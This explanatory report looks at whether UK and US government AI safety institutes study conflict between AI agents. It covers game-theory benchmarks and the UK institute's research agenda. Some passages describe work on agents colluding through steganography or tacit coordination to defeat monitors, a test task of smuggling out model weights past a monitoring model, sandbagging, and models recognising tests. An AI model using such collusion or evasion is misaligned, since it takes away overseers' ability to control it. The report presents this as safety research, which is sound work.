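# How government AI safety institutes treat conflict between AI agents

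## The institutes and the tests they run

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, studies the harm they could do and advises the rest of its government about it. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other countries followed. Most of their published work examines whether a single AI model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon, or what it might do if its developers lost control of it. A newer worry is what researchers call conflict between AI agents. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing system might haggle with a supplier's sales system and reach a deadlock that leaves both companies worse off than a deal they could have struck. A few organisations exist largely to reduce such conflict. It is hard to establish whether the institutes have taken it up, partly because of what they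 are and how much of their work they publish.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, growing out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. People still call it AISI, or UK AISI to distinguish it from other institutes. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications and leave bias and free speech to others.

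In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute describes its staff as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Many came from AI companies and university laboratories. They brief policymakers, help write international protocols and act as an "independent technical partner" to AI companies, which means testing the companies' models and reporting the findings to them.

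UK AISI is a partner to AI developers, not a regulator. It sees models before release because developers let it, which several leading ones agreed to do at the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. No British law requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, wait for the test results or act on them.

Voluntary access limits what testers can do with unreleased models, so it can explain only part of why an institute has or hasn't tested for a particular risk. AI Security Institute staff run tests both before and after release. Once a model is on sale, they need little more permission than any other customer. A government laboratory can have two released models bargain with each other without anyone's special consent.

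### The US centre and its three names

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency better known for measurement than enforcement. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". The centre stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers that month, and became the industry's main federal contact for testing.

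The third name comes from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign from an offhand remark in July 2025 to a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 and an executive order a week later. The order directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". By 12 October, Reuters was using the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

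The centre may get a fourth name. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI is the name on most of its published work and the simplest one to keep.

CAISI also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that allow testing in classified facilities, Nextgov reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions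 with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A week before he announced the 2025 reform, Lutnick ruled out regulation, telling an awards ceremony, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

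An executive order of June 2026 created a second voluntary route to unreleased models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models pass a classified threshold for cyber capability. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the first outside partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges which models meet it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised the framework for this testing in August and had still not published it in September.

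CAISI is also small and unsettled. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his hiring, and the head of NIST was filling in as of November. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Sometime before August, CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models behave, and members of Congress asked why.

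That last fact limits what anyone can conclude about CAISI, because if it ran a test of conflict between agents in the autumn of 2026, the public might well not know. The British staff also write that the sensitivity of their work keeps them from publishing all their methods and aims. A gap in the public record is therefore decent evidence about an institute's public priorities but weaker evidence about what it tests.

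### The International Network

The national bodies also work together through a network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no authority over companies. Its members compare methods and run some tests jointly.

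Countries also make bilateral deals. In May 2026 the UK government announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* that UK AISI and its Australian counterpart would share research findings and information about what the newest models can do, and might exchange staff.

### Agents and principals

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or acting on other systems. A system that compares train fares, buys the ticket and rebooks when the railway cancels the train is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only answers a question about fares is not.

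The official American definition is close to this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide by NIST's CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, covers systems that take in information from their surroundings and "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". Since the September order, such documents call these systems "SI agents". An agent typically consists of a model and software that gives the model tools. The guide adds that a larger system may contain several sub-agents, with more software to manage how they interact.

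So a system can contain many interacting agents that all serve one party's interests. Identifying such cases requires knowing each agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law and economics. When somebody sells a house through an estate agent, for example, the seller is the principal. In a multi-principal setting, the interacting agents serve different principals.

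If a software firm puts twenty agents to work on the same program, they may overwrite each other's files or repeat each other's mistakes, but they all work for the firm, so no bargain between them could leave one side better off at another's expense. When a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent negotiate a lease, the setting is multi-principal because the tenant wants a lower rent and the landlord a higher one. This is true even though there are only two agents and both may run on the same model.

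Some cases are harder to classify. Two departments of one company may give their agents opposed targets, and for most purposes it makes sense to count the departments as two principals. The distinction still matters because "multi-agent system", the most common term in technical writing, covers both the twenty programmers and the two negotiators. Its use in a government document is therefore very weak evidence that the document is meant to address conflict.

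### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Testers distinguish a model's capability, what it can do when pushed, from its propensity, what it tends to do unprompted.

UK AISI's work on self-replication is a capability test of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without human help. The institute's researchers broke self-replication down into the smaller skills it would require, mapped which skills depended on which, and built 50 tasks to cover them, often using mock websites and simulated networks. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) while finishing a legitimate job, without being noticed by a second language model that acts as a monitor.

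A model's success shows that it can do this when told to, but not whether it would ever try. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. This is why UK AISI has a group that gives models extra training until they perform as well as current technology allows, and it is one reason CAISI wants versions with weakened safeguards.

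The institute tested propensity by measuring how often models helped with criminal requests. Staff worked with other parts of the British government to write queries asking for help with crime, some plainly harmful and some ambiguous. One query was how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing. Staff reworded and repeated the queries to get a large set, which they ran on a variety of models. Another language model then sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. A high share of substantial help suggests a high propensity to comply. The behavior is "unprompted" only loosely, since the tester asks for help, but the model still chooses whether to help or refuse. The staff acknowledge that the method was crude, because each query was a single written request with no follow-up and the grading covered only compliance.

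A single test can measure both capability and propensity. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. They got about half of the questions right, and the best got about two thirds, which is a measure of capability. The test also measured propensity, and the models answered most of the time even when they had recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern.

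Capability and propensity tests need different conditions. Removing a model's safeguards helps testers find the limit of its abilities, but it spoils a propensity test, because the safeguards are part of what produces the behaviour being tested. Propensity also varies with the situation. A model that refuses a blunt request may grant a polite one, so a single figure means little without a description of the situation tested. This complicates tests of conflict between agents, because a model that knows how to reach a fair bargain may still reject one, and its choice could depend heavily on the other party.

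### Agendas, tests and grants

An institute can show interest in a risk in three ways. It can put the risk on its research agenda, the list of what it says it will study. It can build a test and measure something, or it can give a grant to outside researchers to do the research. The distinction matters because an institute can do any one of these without the others, and because they differ greatly in strength as evidence.

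UK AISI calls its agenda a "snapshot in time". It covers six areas of risk, from cyber misuse to the wider effects of AI on society, and much of it consists of plans. Under criminal misuse, for instance, UK AISI intended to compare people working on long tasks with an AI model against people who had only internet search. The tests it had run by then were the single written requests described above. CAISI has a similar list of duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits the centre to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, which leaves open what would make another risk demonstrable enough.

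A test takes more commitment. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the result appeared twenty months after the announcement. The two worked without a grant, under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and expertise to a company but no money.

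Grants are the easiest of the three to misread. UK AISI funds a lot of outside research, and a grant shows that someone there thought the proposal worth public money. It doesn't show that the institute's own staff work on the subject, or that any company's model will be tested as a result. An institute could fund a university team to study bargaining between AI agents for years without its own testers ever having two agents bargain.

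## Conflict between AI agents and how it is measured

Agents can be in conflict without being hostile to each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines conflict as any wasteful outcome of a mixed-motive interaction, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly clash. An outcome is wasteful if another outcome would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Examples include most wars, a lawsuit that costs both sides more than a settlement would have, and a fishery that rival fleets have emptied.

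The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published the report in February 2025. Many later studies of interacting agents cite it, and its categories are the most useful for deciding what a given test measures.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. Failures to align actions despite a shared goal are called miscoordination. To produce an example, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which have drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Both models had the goal of letting an ambulance through, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

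Conflict arises when agents' goals differ but overlap. Two chess players can't be in conflict in this sense, because one's gain is always the other's loss, so no deal could benefit both. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests the algorithms had learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense.

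Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They don't expect the same of conflict or collusion, because these come from the agents' incentives. A more capable agent may act on those incentives more effectively.

The report also lists seven risk factors, circumstances that make these failures likelier:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another doesn't;
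- network effects, where a small change in how agents connect alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or market competition favours bad behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback between trading programs that contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has;
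- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings for attack that interacting agents create.

Information and commitment are the most closely connected to conflict. Suppose a seller's agent would accept £8,000 for a used machine and a buyer's agent would pay £10,000, but neither knows the other's limit. Each can get a better price by demanding more, but risks the other walking away. Sometimes their demands are incompatible and the sale falls through, although both would have gained from a price of £9,000. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that such uncertainty can make it impossible to guarantee that worthwhile trades go ahead. Cleverer agents won't necessarily do better, since each still benefits from hiding its limit.

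An agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action, so that it can't back out or would lose by doing so. Two agents that both prefer a deal may not trust each other to keep it without commitments. But the ability to make commitments also makes threats more believable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead. It was both a convincing deterrent and dangerous because there would have been little chance to call off a launch. Hammond and colleagues worry that people will hand decisions to AI agents partly to make their own threats credible in this way.

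### A worked example

A small game shows how a loss can occur when nobody makes a mistake. Two companies' agents, A and B, want the same block of time on a shared computer. Each can hold out for the whole block or yield. If both yield, they split the time and get 3 points each. If one holds and the other yields, the holder gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both hold, neither uses the computer and both get 0. Each cell below gives A's points and then B's.

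| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A holds | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A expects B to hold with probability *p*. If A holds, it gets 5 when B yields and nothing when B holds, which averages 5(1 − *p*). If A yields, it gets 3 when B yields and 1 when B holds, which averages 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*. The two averages are equal when 5 − 5*p* = 3 − 2*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3. A should hold if *p* is below 2/3 and yield if it is above.

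The game has three Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own. In two of them, one agent always holds and the other always yields. Those two are stable, but the agents need a way to decide which of them yields, and two strangers (or two copies of one model) may not have one. In the third, both agents use the same strategy, each holding with probability 2/3.

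Both then hold with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and get nothing. In the other 5/9 of cases their points add up to 6, so the expected total is 5/9 × 6, or about 3.33. They could get 6 every time by splitting the block, or by tossing a coin for it and sticking to the result.

Each agent here may be serving its own principal faithfully. Neither A's company nor B's could raise its expected score by giving its agent different instructions if the other agent's behavior stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues make the general point, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that making every agent loyal to its principal doesn't prevent losses that arise between principals.

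In this example, when one agent holds and the other yields, the result is lopsided but not wasteful, because no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. Counting every aggressive move as conflict would therefore exaggerate the problem. A test should instead measure how often both agents hold and how much they lose when they do.

### What a test of conflict needs

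A conflict evaluation tests how often agents in a mixed-motive interaction end up in conflict, and how large the resulting losses are. It must meet four conditions, and many tests that sound relevant fail at least one. There must be two or more agents. They must serve different principals, or at least have separate scores that stand in for principals. Their interests must be partly opposed, so that they have something to fight over and something to lose by fighting. Finally, the testers must measure the losses from failing to agree.

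*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) examines a bluffing game in which two models each receive a secret number from one to six and announce a number at least as high. The higher claim earns points, and each model can challenge the other's claim. The game measures deception rather than conflict. The models have separate scores and good reason to deceive each other, but whatever one wins from a challenge the other loses, and the claims give them a combined three points every round, or two if they tie. The pair therefore has almost nothing to lose jointly, and there is hardly any bad outcome that a deal could prevent. The study also includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which does measure conflict because each player gains by betraying the other but both suffer if both do it.

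Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, describe the party game Werewolf as mixed-motive. They changed one player's goal but not its role, and found that its private reasoning shifted while its public remarks showed little sign of the change. This is useful evidence about hidden aims, but it doesn't show what agents lose when they fail to reach a bargain.

Loyalty tests come closer to measuring conflict between agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built 75 tasks in which an agent represents one party while talking to another whose interests may partly conflict with that party's, such as a vendor who presses it for information or concessions. But the score depends on whether the agent stays loyal to its own side, so an agent that revealed nothing, conceded nothing and left every negotiation without a deal might score rather well.

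An attack on an undefended network fails at the start, because there is only one side. Adding a defending agent gives the test two principals, but if the attacker simply wants in and the defender simply wants it out, their interests are opposed almost completely. The case changes if the attacker locks the victim's files and demands a ransom. Then both sides would prefer some settlements to the destruction of the files, and a tester could measure how often the talks collapse. (Whether anybody should want such talks to go smoothly is another matter.)

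Two sellers' agents that fix prices meet the first three conditions easily, but the harm comes from their agreement. This is collusion, because the sellers earn more than they would by competing, at their customers' expense. A tester could use the same set-up to measure conflict by recording the profits that sellers lose in a price war, but few competition authorities would consider a small loss a good result. To judge whether a failure to cooperate is harmful, the tester therefore has to consider the effects on others as well as the players' payoffs.

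### What three studies from 2026 found

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to turn such games into a safety test. It contains 1,535 written scenarios based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has about 1,600 usable entries on harms from AI. GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 entries that involve strategic choices by several parties, wrote scenarios to fit six simple two-player games, and checked the results for realism and correct structure. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or race ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. Each of the fifteen models tested played against a copy of itself.

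The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases. This figure mixes conflict with miscoordination, because in some of the games both players prefer the same outcome and only have to coordinate on it. The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are clearer tests of conflict. Chicken has the same structure as the quarrel over computer time. Models reached the highest combined payoff in 47% of prisoner's dilemma scenarios and 77% of Chicken scenarios. The researchers attribute the better result in Chicken to the catastrophe that follows when neither side gives way.

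Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best total 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. More capable models did not consistently do better. Pairing different models lowered scores by about six points on average, with most of the loss falling on the most cooperative models.

Cobben and colleagues then added descriptions of various institutions to the prompts. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 points, to over 90%. Messages and binding contracts helped a little overall but made outcomes worse in Chicken. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, and mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. As the worked example shows, an agent that is sure its opponent will yield does best by holding,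 so assuring both agents that the other will yield can cause a collision.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such arrangements in more depth. Six models played four social dilemmas, games in which a player can benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating. Each model played every other under instructions to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions. Without any such arrangement, the newer models almost always defected. The table shows how far each arrangement moved the players from universal defection (0%) towards universal cooperation (100%), measured by their payoffs. Its last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones.

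| Arrangement | How it works | Average result | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One encounter, no history | 7% | 2% |
| Fuller reputation | Players see a new partner's record and the records of its earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Simple reputation | Players see only the partner's own recent record | 32% | – |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Players may delegate to a third party whose rules they know | 70% | 100% |
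| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players could sustain full cooperation under each of these arrangements. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used that opportunity. Extra information about reputations seems to have hindered them. The effect of selection is encouraging because it means the models that cooperated under these rules also earned more, without anyone having to make them nicer.

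In the traveller's dilemma, one of the four games in CoopEval, two players each choose a price level, and they "cooperate" by both choosing the highest. Undercutting is a cooperation failure for the players, but a customer might call it competition. A high CoopEval score therefore can't be read as a safety result without considering who else is involved.

Both studies used small groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups, in which each agent works for a different user. They give the example of an online service with limited capacity. Each agent can send requests freely or hold back a little, and if too many don't hold back, the service slows down for everyone. The agents are anonymous and can't discuss the problem.

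Running hundreds of models through every round of a game would be expensive, so the researchers instead asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a program. They asked for selfish strategies in half the requests and for strategies that would serve the group in the other half. This produced 9,216 programs for three games: paying into a common fund, preventing a disaster that requires enough contributors, and harvesting a resource that can run out.

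In the last part of the study, 512 simulated users copied the model and attitude chosen by users who were doing better. After 2,000 generations, groups of four achieved 65%, 57% and 91% of the possible welfare in the three games, on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%). Selfish strategies had taken over in groups of 64, which achieved 4%, 23% and 15%.

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperators survive in small groups because some of these groups happen to consist entirely of cooperators, and those groups do very well. The payoffs also play a part. In the common fund game, each contribution doubles and everyone shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Selfishness therefore has a bigger advantage in the larger group, and the comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of group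 size itself. The agents played repeatedly but had none of the other arrangements that helped in CoopEval. The researchers present their results as a sign of where the risks lie, not as a forecast.

### Whether the results carry over

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were both tested in GT-HarmBench and CoopEval. In GT-HarmBench's prisoner's dilemma scenarios, they reached the best joint outcome 75% and 59% of the time, respectively. In CoopEval, where they played a bare game and were instructed to maximise their own points, they almost always defected. It's hard to say from these results whether either model is "cooperative".

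When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found in 12,000 pairings that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much models cooperated, even though this leaves the strategic problem unchanged. The size of the effect depended on the model and the language of the prompt.

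Mistakes in the testing software can be just as damaging. Pechon-Elkins and Chun re-examined the first release of their benchmark and found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing. The software had silently recorded a fixed move for each missing answer. The researchers had also calculated the ideal bluffing rate for a slightly different game from the one the models played. A bug had also reversed a finding about wording: rephrasing the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. Few benchmarks get an audit this thorough, though others probably need one.

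The strongest published criticism comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also published the taxonomy. In its *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". Simple games are easy to interpret, but we learn little from them about complicated situations. Complicated games are more realistic, but they make it hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that reasons well. Famous games also appear in the models' training data, so a model may be repeating what it has read about them.

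Tilli is particularly worried that a tester might mistake a model's cooperation for good character when the model simply hasn't worked out how to take advantage of its partner. GPT-4o, the oldest model in CoopEval, illustrates this. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but in some cases it had recognised that another move was better and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The criticism applies less to the newer models, which defected when that benefited them and cooperated when an arrangement made cooperation beneficial. They mostly explained both choices in terms of their own interests.

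Cooperativeness also involves more than reasoning skill. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that, across 38 games, models from different companies grew alike in competitive play but still differed in how they cooperated. An ordinary capability test would miss that difference. The study did not test whether the difference would persist in natural conversation with real money at stake.

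A model may also cooperate from habit, which makes its cooperation harder to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested whether models' contributions changed with the risk of a shared loss. Most models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even at zero, when contributing achieved nothing. When models were told that only their own payoff mattered, just one, GPT-5.6 Luna, went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its share at high risk. According to the study, games between copies of one model can't easily expose this habit, because a model that reasons about the game and one that follows a fixed rule may make the same choices. This is a problem for GT-HarmBench's main results, which come from such games.

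Human behaviour is also a poor guide to how agents will behave. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Each model either cooperated far more often than people do or did not cooperate at all. When players could pay to punish others, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment, although punishment is supposed to raise contributions. Arrangements that prevent conflict among people therefore need to be tested again on agents.

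Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. Cobben and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning of ten models for signs of this, and it found them in 0.34% of samples. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) accepts that behaviour in simplified simulations may not predict behaviour elsewhere, but warns against dismissing it as "not real". Models always infer what people expect of them, in ordinary use as well as in tests.

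These objections apply most strongly to single scores, such as the claim that a model cooperates 60% of the time. Comparisons within one set-up are more reliable because the wording and scoring stay the same while one thing changes. Readers still need to check what changed, since two studies can use the same term for different things. Contracts gave the best results in CoopEval, where the agents proposed payments to each other and voted on them, but added only three points in GT-HarmBench, where a passage in the prompt announced a binding agreement.

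The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes instead measuring the properties of individual agents that make conflict more or less likely. It lists five groups of properties: basic motives, such as altruism or spite; the ability to understand other agents; communication and commitments; attitudes to social norms; and strategic skill. Researchers would have to establish how much of a property an agent has and, separately, how that property affects the outcome when agents meet. As an example of such an effect, the essay cites Piatti and colleagues (2024), who found that models managed shared resources more sustainably after considering what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

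One advantage is that a tester can examine a single property through many different tasks, so an odd result from one prompt matters less. Some of those tasks would also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. But the essay concedes that a badly defined property could make a lot of work useless. It adds that current models' motives mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless, and so may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

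The quarrel over computer time shows why measuring agents' properties can't fully replace testing them in games. Neither agent is spiteful, dishonest or stupid, yet they lose 44% of what they could have had. The foundation's list includes a property that would help, a tendency to look for deals that leave both sides better off, such as a coin toss. But an agent that proposes the toss still needs a partner that accepts it and abides by the result, and a tester can only find out how often that happens by putting the two together. The essay also includes a role for simulated games, to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

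## Collusion, market instability and agent teams in the UK institute's work

UK AISI has the models, staff and simulated environments to have two agents bargain and to count the deals that fail. Its research agenda, published on 6 May 2025, is the best public guide to whether it has planned to do so. No later edition seems to exist. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's blog posts up to late October 2026, has only one entry for a research agenda, and the institute's website still carried the 2025 text in June 2026.

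The agenda devotes only a few lines to interacting agents. It describes them as a threat to human control, a possible cause of market instability, and a way to get better performance out of a model. It also describes two games in which one player tries to beat another, but contains nothing about negotiation, bargaining or conflict between agents. A summary from the same day by the trade body techUK, *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), doesn't mention interacting agents.

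The table compares the agenda's plans with the four conditions for a conflict evaluation.

| Plan in the agenda | Two or more agents | Different principals | Partly opposed interests | Measures losses from failing to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hidden coordination and collusion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tracking instability in markets or communications | Yes | Usually | Often | No |
| Teams of agents | Yes | No | No | No |
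| Detective game | Sometimes | Separate goals | No | No |
| Debate | Yes | Separate scores | No | No |

### Collusion against restrictions

The plans to test for collusion come under "Autonomous Systems", the part of the agenda about AI escaping human control. AI companies use agents to write code and run experiments on their own systems. A company might stop these agents from communicating so they can't plan an attack together. UK AISI's staff wanted to know when this restriction would fail.

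Agents might collude through steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. They might also coordinate without sending a message. In a puzzle made famous by the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a time or place. Many choose Grand Central Station at noon because they expect the other person to think of it too. Two copies of one model might be very good at this, since they are likely to favor the same choices.

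The staff also planned to study collusion as a way around automated monitors. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically have one advanced agent review another's actions and written reasoning. This arrangement is useless if the monitor helps the agent it is supposed to watch. The institute's control team, which works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check, was considering several defences. Another model could paraphrase text so that any hidden code gets lost. The team could also use activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, or several monitors at once.

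Tests of this kind could measure how often agents make the same choice without communicating, or how often a monitor lets through something it should have stopped. They meet only the first of the four conditions, because the agents all work for one company and the ones that collude have the same goal.

The ability to coordinate, which makes collusion dangerous, could also prevent some conflicts. In the quarrel over computer time, the two agents lost out because they had no way to decide which should yield. If both could guess that the agent whose name comes second in the alphabet should yield, they would never both hold out. A model that coordinates well enough to alarm UK AISI's testers might therefore do better than most when it represents a buyer or a tenant. So a low collusion score doesn't show that a model will avoid conflict, and it may even be a slightly bad sign.

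### Instability in markets and communications

The agenda comes closest to conflict between AI agents in a single item on a list of risks. Under "Societal Resilience", an area of work new in 2025, staff planned to model how several large risks were developing. One was "instability in markets or communications resulting from multiple AI agents interacting". The others included people relying too heavily on AI and the effects of changes in the labour market.

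The agenda doesn't explain how agents would cause the instability. In markets, the most likely mechanism is feedback, where each program's trades set off more trades by the others. Feedback of this kind contributed to the flash crash of 2010. In communications, agents that summarise and forward each other's messages might spread a false report faster than people could correct it.

Agents in a real market usually have different principals, and their interests often clash in part. Some instability would even count as conflict. Suppose that two investment funds each need to sell a large holding in the same company, and that both use agents to do it. If both sell gradually, each fund gets £10 million. If one dumps its shares at once while the other sells gradually, the first gets £11 million and the second £6 million. If both dump their shares, the price collapses and each gets £7 million. Each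 agent does better by dumping, whatever the other does, so both funds end up £3 million worse off than if they had agreed to go slowly. (A regulator might have views on that agreement.)

But prices can also crash without this kind of loss. If agents overreact to a false rumour and the price recovers an hour later, some traders lose what others gain, and there may be no deal that all of them would have preferred. Because the price crashes in both cases, a tester trying to identify conflict would also have to estimate what the agents could have got by agreeing.

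UK AISI planned to collect data on how organisations use AI, and to add interviews, case studies and field observation. This could reveal that a market had become less stable since agents arrived, which would be valuable to know. UK AISI could use these methods to monitor the risk, but they include no controlled test of how agents behave towards each other.

### Teams of agents

The third passage is about the institute's post-training group, which tries to find out the most that a model can do. In 2025 the group planned to "deepen analysis of sub-agent and multi-agent systems" to understand how to bring out a model's full performance. This passage is the easiest to misread, because its mention of "emergent behaviours, agent coordination and interactions that single-agent systems may not reveal" sounds like research into the dangers of groups of agents.

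A criminal who wants to break into a bank's network could have one agent look for weaknesses, a second write code to exploit them and a third check the work. If the team succeeds where a single agent fails, a government that tests only the single agent will underestimate the risk. The natural measurement is therefore the team's success rate compared with that of one agent on the same task, preferably with the same amount of computing power.

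The members of such a team share a principal and a goal, so testers who read the transcripts might learn a lot about miscoordination but not about conflict.

### A detective game and a debate

Two other projects in the agenda do set players against each other. One is a game the institute built to study deception, in which a detective chats with a target and tries to work out the target's gender. The target is told either to be honest or to deceive. People can play either role, and so can a chatbot that staff designed to seem as human as possible.

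The game never produces a mixed-motive interaction. A deceptive target succeeds only if the detective fails, while an honest target wants the detective to get the right answer. The staff wanted to learn how well AI can read and manipulate people, which doesn't require a game where the players could strike a bargain.

The other project is debate, a method for training AI systems to be honest. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed it with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems try to persuade a human judge of opposing answers to a question too hard for the judge to settle alone. The hope is that lies will be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. The alignment team planned to test whether debate improves results. It was also working on a known weakness, that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would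 take an honest one far too long to refute.

In debate, the opposition between the agents is deliberate and should be complete, because debaters who found a compromise that suited them both would be colluding against the judge. Debate shows why game theory in a government document needn't have anything to do with conflict. The agenda mentions game theory by name twice, once for the mathematics of alignment and once for ways to catch sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do.

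### What the institute has published since

UK AISI published almost a hundred blog posts between February 2024 and late October 2026. None mentions negotiation, bargaining or conflict between agents in its title or summary.

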